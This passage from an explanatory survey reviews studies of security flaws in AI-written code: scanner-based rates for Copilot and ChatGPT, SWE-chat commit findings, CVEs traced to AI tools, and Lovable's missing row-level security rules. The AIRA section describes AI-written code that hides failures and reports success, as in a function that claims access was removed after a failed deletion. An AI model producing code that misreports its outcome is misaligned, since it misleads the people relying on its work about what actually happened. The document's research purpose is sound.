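Agents with their own GitHub accounts are easier still to identify, and their pull requests stay on record even if nobody accepts them. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) used the scanner Semgrep to look for new flaws in 675 agent pull requests meant to improve security. Of the 102 still open, about 24 had at least one finding. Maintainers had not accepted any of those 24, so their findings should not be counted as flaws in the projects. Identifying agents by their accounts also misses those that work through a person's account, as they did at Bashi AI.

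Finally, researchers can match commits with records of developers' conversations with an agent, as in *SWE-chat* (2026). These records are the best evidence of who wrote what, but only for developers whose sessions researchers can access.

All these methods miss some AI-written code, which can then be counted as human-written in comparisons. If AI code is less secure, this makes the difference look smaller than it is.

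### Weaknesses in labelled files

Fu and colleagues searched GitHub for Python and JavaScript code that developers attributed to Copilot, CodeWhisperer or Codeium. They left out solutions to simple programming exercises. In the 2025 version of their paper, they analysed 733 snippets (files or parts of files), 672 of them from Copilot.

The researchers ran two scanners on each snippet, then checked the warnings by hand to remove false alarms and confirm that the AI had written the faulty code. They found security weaknesses in 200 snippets (27.3%), with a rate of 29.5% for Python and 24.2% for JavaScript. The often-quoted figure of "around 30%" is the Python result.

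The 200 snippets contained 628 weaknesses of 43 types. These included 27 cases of SQL injection and 39 of operating-system command injection, which can be very serious. But the most common weakness, with 114 cases, was the use of predictable random numbers. This matters if a program generates passwords or login tokens, but hardly at all if it rolls dice in a single-player game. Fu and colleagues found that game code was particularly prone to this weakness. The 628 also included 14 function calls with the wrong number of arguments and 7 pieces of code that can never run, and most of these mistakes would be of little use to an attacker.

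Most of the projects were small and had few followers, so a flaw in one of them may affect only its author. However, one project in the sample had 1,672 stars.

Schreiber and Tippe collected a larger sample in February 2024. Their search returned 82,413 results, but most were duplicates, documents or files in languages they could not analyse. They kept 7,703 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files. More than nine in ten of these came from ChatGPT.

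They then removed 586 files in which the search phrase was not in a comment. Nearly half of these had matched the search because the word "from" appeared in a line that loads a library. Of the remaining 7,117 files, 861 (12.1%) contained at least one weakness that the scanner CodeQL could detect.

The 12.1% covers all three languages. For Python alone, the rates were 16.2% for ChatGPT and 18.5% for Copilot. JavaScript files had rates of about 9%, and TypeScript files had rates of 2.5% for ChatGPT and 7.1% for Copilot.

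Schreiber and Tippe also compared the tools by average lines of code per weakness, and on that basis suggested Copilot for Python and TypeScript and ChatGPT for JavaScript. However, dividing the total lines in their tables by the total weaknesses reverses the ranking in all three languages. In Python, for example, this gives one weakness per 163 lines for Copilot and one per 229 for ChatGPT, whereas the paper's averages are 1,739 and 399. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so its advice on choosing a tool is unreliable.

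### Why 12% and 27% can both be right

The two studies seem to disagree about how often AI-written code is flawed because they measured different things. Programming language explains a little of the gap, since Schreiber and Tippe included TypeScript, which had the lowest rates, but Fu and colleagues also found higher rates than they did in both Python and JavaScript. File length doesn't explain the gap, since files averaged 161 lines in the larger study and 181 in the smaller one.

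The difference in scanners probably matters much more. Schreiber and Tippe used only CodeQL. Fu and colleagues added a second scanner for each language and counted a snippet if either scanner found a weakness. Bandit, their second scanner for Python, reported 235 security issues, compared with a final total of 387 weaknesses in Python code. Bandit flags every use of Python's ordinary random-number functions, which probably accounts for many of the 114 cases of predictable random numbers.

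Suppose CodeQL flags 12 files out of 100 and a second scanner flags 22, including 4 that CodeQL also flagged. For the same code, a study using only CodeQL would report 12%, while a study using both scanners would report 12 + 22 − 4 = 30%.

The samples differed too. Fu and colleagues studied mostly Copilot code, while Schreiber and Tippe studied mostly ChatGPT code. Fu and colleagues also left out simple exercises, which rarely contain anything an attacker could exploit, and Schreiber and Tippe did not. But Fu and colleagues removed false alarms by hand, which lowered their figure.

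Scanners raise false alarms and miss design flaws, so neither percentage is the share of AI-written files that an attacker could exploit. The rates are lower than in most tests that focus on security-sensitive tasks, as we would expect from ordinary projects. Neither team scanned similar human-written files for comparison.

Fu and colleagues also tested whether Copilot Chat could repair 90 Copilot snippets containing 295 weaknesses. The built-in "fix" command removed 19.3% of the weaknesses. Asking Copilot Chat to find and fix security weaknesses removed 31.8%, and including the scanners' warnings in the request removed 55.5%.

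With the warnings, Copilot corrected 54 of the 55 cases of predictable random numbers, a flaw that is often harmless. It corrected only 6 of 42 cases of code injection and none of the 15 cases of operating-system command injection, which are both much more dangerous. The researchers judged the repairs by running the scanners again, which doesn't show whether the programs still worked.

### Comparisons with human-written code

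*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) compared 955 AI-attributed files with 955 matched human-written files. A scanner reported 415 high-severity problems in the AI files, 80% more than the 231 in the human files. The scanner looks mainly for code that hides its own failures, and it does not look for security vulnerabilities.

For example, a company might use a function like this when an employee leaves:

```
def remove_access(user):
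    try:
        delete_account(user)
    except Exception:
        log("could not delete account")
    return "Access removed"
```

If the deletion fails, the function logs the error but still reports success. The manager believes that the former employee can no longer log in, and may not find out otherwise until something goes wrong. The hidden failure is a security problem here, though the same pattern would only be annoying in a program that resizes photos.

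Parris took the AI files from pull requests by coding agents and the human files from other GitHub pull requests. He excluded any human files with signs of AI use, matched the two groups by programming language and file size, and took no more than four human files from any one project. The AI files had more high-severity problems in all three languages he tested, with the largest relative gap in Python. Most types of problem were about equally common in both groups, or more common in the human files. The main difference was in error handling, where the AI files had 263 failures and the human files had 185.

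The matching makes this a fairer comparison than most, but files of the same length can serve very different purposes. A file that calls a payment service has more errors to handle than one that defines colours. A few bad files can also distort the totals. In Parris's earlier pilot, one human-written file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity problems in the human TypeScript group. He also designed the scanner to detect a pattern he already believed was typical of AI code, so it would be useful for someone else to repeat the study with a different tool.

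*SWE-chat* is more directly about security. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit, counted the new findings in the changed files, and sorted the commits by how much of the code an agent had written.

| Type of commit | New security findings per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|
| Vibe-coded | 0.47 |
| Collaborative | 0.15 |
| Human-only | 0.12 |

Vibe-coded commits had nearly four times as many findings per line as human-only commits. Collaborative commits were much closer to the human-only rate, which suggests that an assistant does little harm when the developer stays involved. This is some of the best evidence from real projects on the effects of leaving the coding to an agent.

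The evidence is still observational because developers chose how to work on each change, so the type of work could explain part of the difference. Developers may vibe-code a new web application but write small changes to an established program by hand, and new web code offers more opportunities for vulnerabilities. They may also take over from the agent when they know a change is sensitive.

The findings are also scanner alerts, and when Chen and colleagues checked Semgrep's alerts on agents' code, only about one in nine was a definite vulnerability. If the false-alarm rate is the same for all three types of commit, the ratios still hold, although the true numbers are much lower. If the rate is higher for agents' code, the alerts exaggerate the gap.

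The categories describe who wrote the code, not whether anyone reviewed it. A developer could read every line of a vibe-coded commit before accepting it, or write half of a collaborative commit and never read the rest. Researchers can't measure the effect of review from a repository alone, because it doesn't record what the developer read.

### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Scanner alerts may be harmless, but a published security advisory normally describes a confirmed flaw. Many of these flaws receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) number, which identifies a particular flaw in a particular product. A CWE number identifies a type of flaw, such as SQL injection.

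The *Vibe Security Radar*, from Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab, tracks vulnerabilities that AI tools introduced. It lists 78 cases from 1 May 2025 to 24 March 2026, 43 of them critical or high in severity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* reports 6 cases in January 2026, 15 in February and at least 35 in March, which leaves about 20 for the last eight months of 2025.

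There is no newer total, so it is unclear whether the rapid growth continued. Panorama's *Vibe Coding*, an Italian magazine article written after mid-July 2026, still gave the figure of 78 and the same end date in March.

According to Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar*, the researchers start with the commit that fixed a vulnerability and use a tool called `git blame` to find the earlier commit that introduced the faulty lines. If that earlier commit carries an AI tool's label, a language model examines the vulnerability and judges whether the commit caused it.

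One recent entry concerns OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant that people can connect to their chat services. Its owner could restrict who could message it through Feishu, a workplace chat service, by listing permitted user IDs. But the program also compared that list with senders' display names, so an attacker could get past the restriction by changing their display name to a permitted ID.

Another version of OpenClaw had a similar restriction for a different chat service. If the list of permitted users was empty, the program let senders through when it should have refused them.

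The method misses a case if the fix is not public, if the search leads to the wrong commit or if someone has removed the AI label. Only 24% of the 46,831 advisories the project scanned had a fix it could use. Tracing a flaw to its origin is also hard in general, and Chen and colleagues could do it reliably for only about one vulnerability in twenty when they built their benchmark.

Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, estimated the true number at 400 to 700 cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That is five to ten times as many as the project had found. The estimate is plausible, but it depends on guesses about code that isn't labeled as AI-written.

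OpenClaw shows how large the undercount could be. In *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, Zhao told The Register that the project had more than 300 security advisories and seemed to be heavily vibe-coded. Most of the AI labels were gone, so the team could confirm only about 20 cases. Some of the others may be human mistakes, but probably not all of them.

Those 20 or so cases made up more than a quarter of the 74 the project had found by 20 March. OpenClaw also accounted for five of the ten recent entries shown on the project's website. Part of the rise in early 2026 may therefore reflect security researchers' attention to a single program. More use of labelled agents would also raise the count, even if each line of AI code were as secure as before.

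The comparison between tools is no more reliable. Claude Code was responsible for eight of the same ten entries and Devin for the other two. Claude Code signs its commits by default, while a Copilot completion usually leaves no trace, so the list makes tools that label their work look worse than tools that don't.

Zhao warned against treating the project's count (78 of 46,831, or under 0.2%) as the share of vulnerabilities caused by AI, because the remaining cases are not necessarily human-written. Many could not be traced at all, and others may be in code that predates AI assistants.

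In Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes*, Zhao said that the vulnerabilities his team found "lead to breaches". Some may well have done so, but the list counts flaws, and an advisory is not evidence that anyone exploited the flaw. A commit's AI label also doesn't show whether a person read the code before accepting it.

### Lovable and the missing access rules

Some serious flaws are hard to find by scanning one file at a time, because they depend on how an application and its database work together. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) uses several AI agents to audit whole applications and then validates the flaws they report. Panorama describes a preliminary study of vibe-coded applications that found exposed secrets, unchecked input and inadequate access checks. The best-known case of inadequate access checks involves Lovable, a Swedish company whose product builds web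 applications from plain-language descriptions.

If a customer asks Lovable for a site where people can create a profile and log in, it generates the pages, the login form and the code that stores the profiles. The affected applications kept their data in a database hosted by another company, Supabase, and visitors' browsers communicated with it directly.

To do this, the browser needs a key, which any visitor can find in the page's code. This is a normal part of Supabase's design, because the key is not supposed to protect the data. That is the job of *row-level security*, a set of rules in the database that determine which rows each person can read or change. A rule for the profile site could look like this:

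```
ALTER TABLE profiles ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY "read own profile" ON profiles
FOR SELECT USING (auth.uid() = user_id);
```

The first command turns on the protection. The second lets logged-in users read only their own rows. Without such rules, a stranger can use the public key to download the whole table of user profiles.

The owner of the site is unlikely to notice the problem. If they log in and open their profile, the page requests only their own row, so they see the right information, and the same happens if they test with a second account. To find the flaw, they would have to bypass the page and send their own request to the database, or know that the rules should exist and check for them. Many of Lovable's customers choose it because they are not programmers, and they can't be expected to think of either.

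In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, found this flaw in Linkable, a Lovable-built site that turned people's LinkedIn profiles into web pages. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 applications that Lovable featured on its website. In 170 of them (10.3%), missing or inadequate access rules exposed data to people who had not logged in. The exposed data included names, email addresses, financial information and secret keys for other services.

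Palmer reported the problem to Lovable in March and published it in May as CVE-2025-48757. According to the CVE record, attackers could read data from the affected sites and write to their databases.

Replit had a commercial interest in showing that Lovable's product was insecure, but anyone could check the flaw by sending a request to an affected site. The 10.3% figure may not hold for all Lovable applications, because the sample came from the company's showcase. Featured sites may have had more careful owners than most, but they may also have stored more data about real users.

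Lovable disputed the CVE, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. The argument has some merit, since only the owner knows who should see which data. A shop's price list should be public, for example, but its customers' addresses should not. But Lovable generated the application and the way it connected to its database, and a customer who had never heard of row-level security was poorly placed to take responsibility for it.

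The company also said publicly that its product had become much better at building secure applications in the previous few months, but was not yet as secure as it wanted. In April, before the CVE appeared, it had added a security scan that customers could run before publishing. Palmer objected that the scan checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. For example, a rule that let everyone read every row would have passed.

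Palmer's scan tested the finished sites from outside, so it could not show what the owners of the 170 applications had done before publishing them. Some may never have looked at the code. Others may have read it, or asked Lovable whether the site was secure, without realising that the rules were missing.
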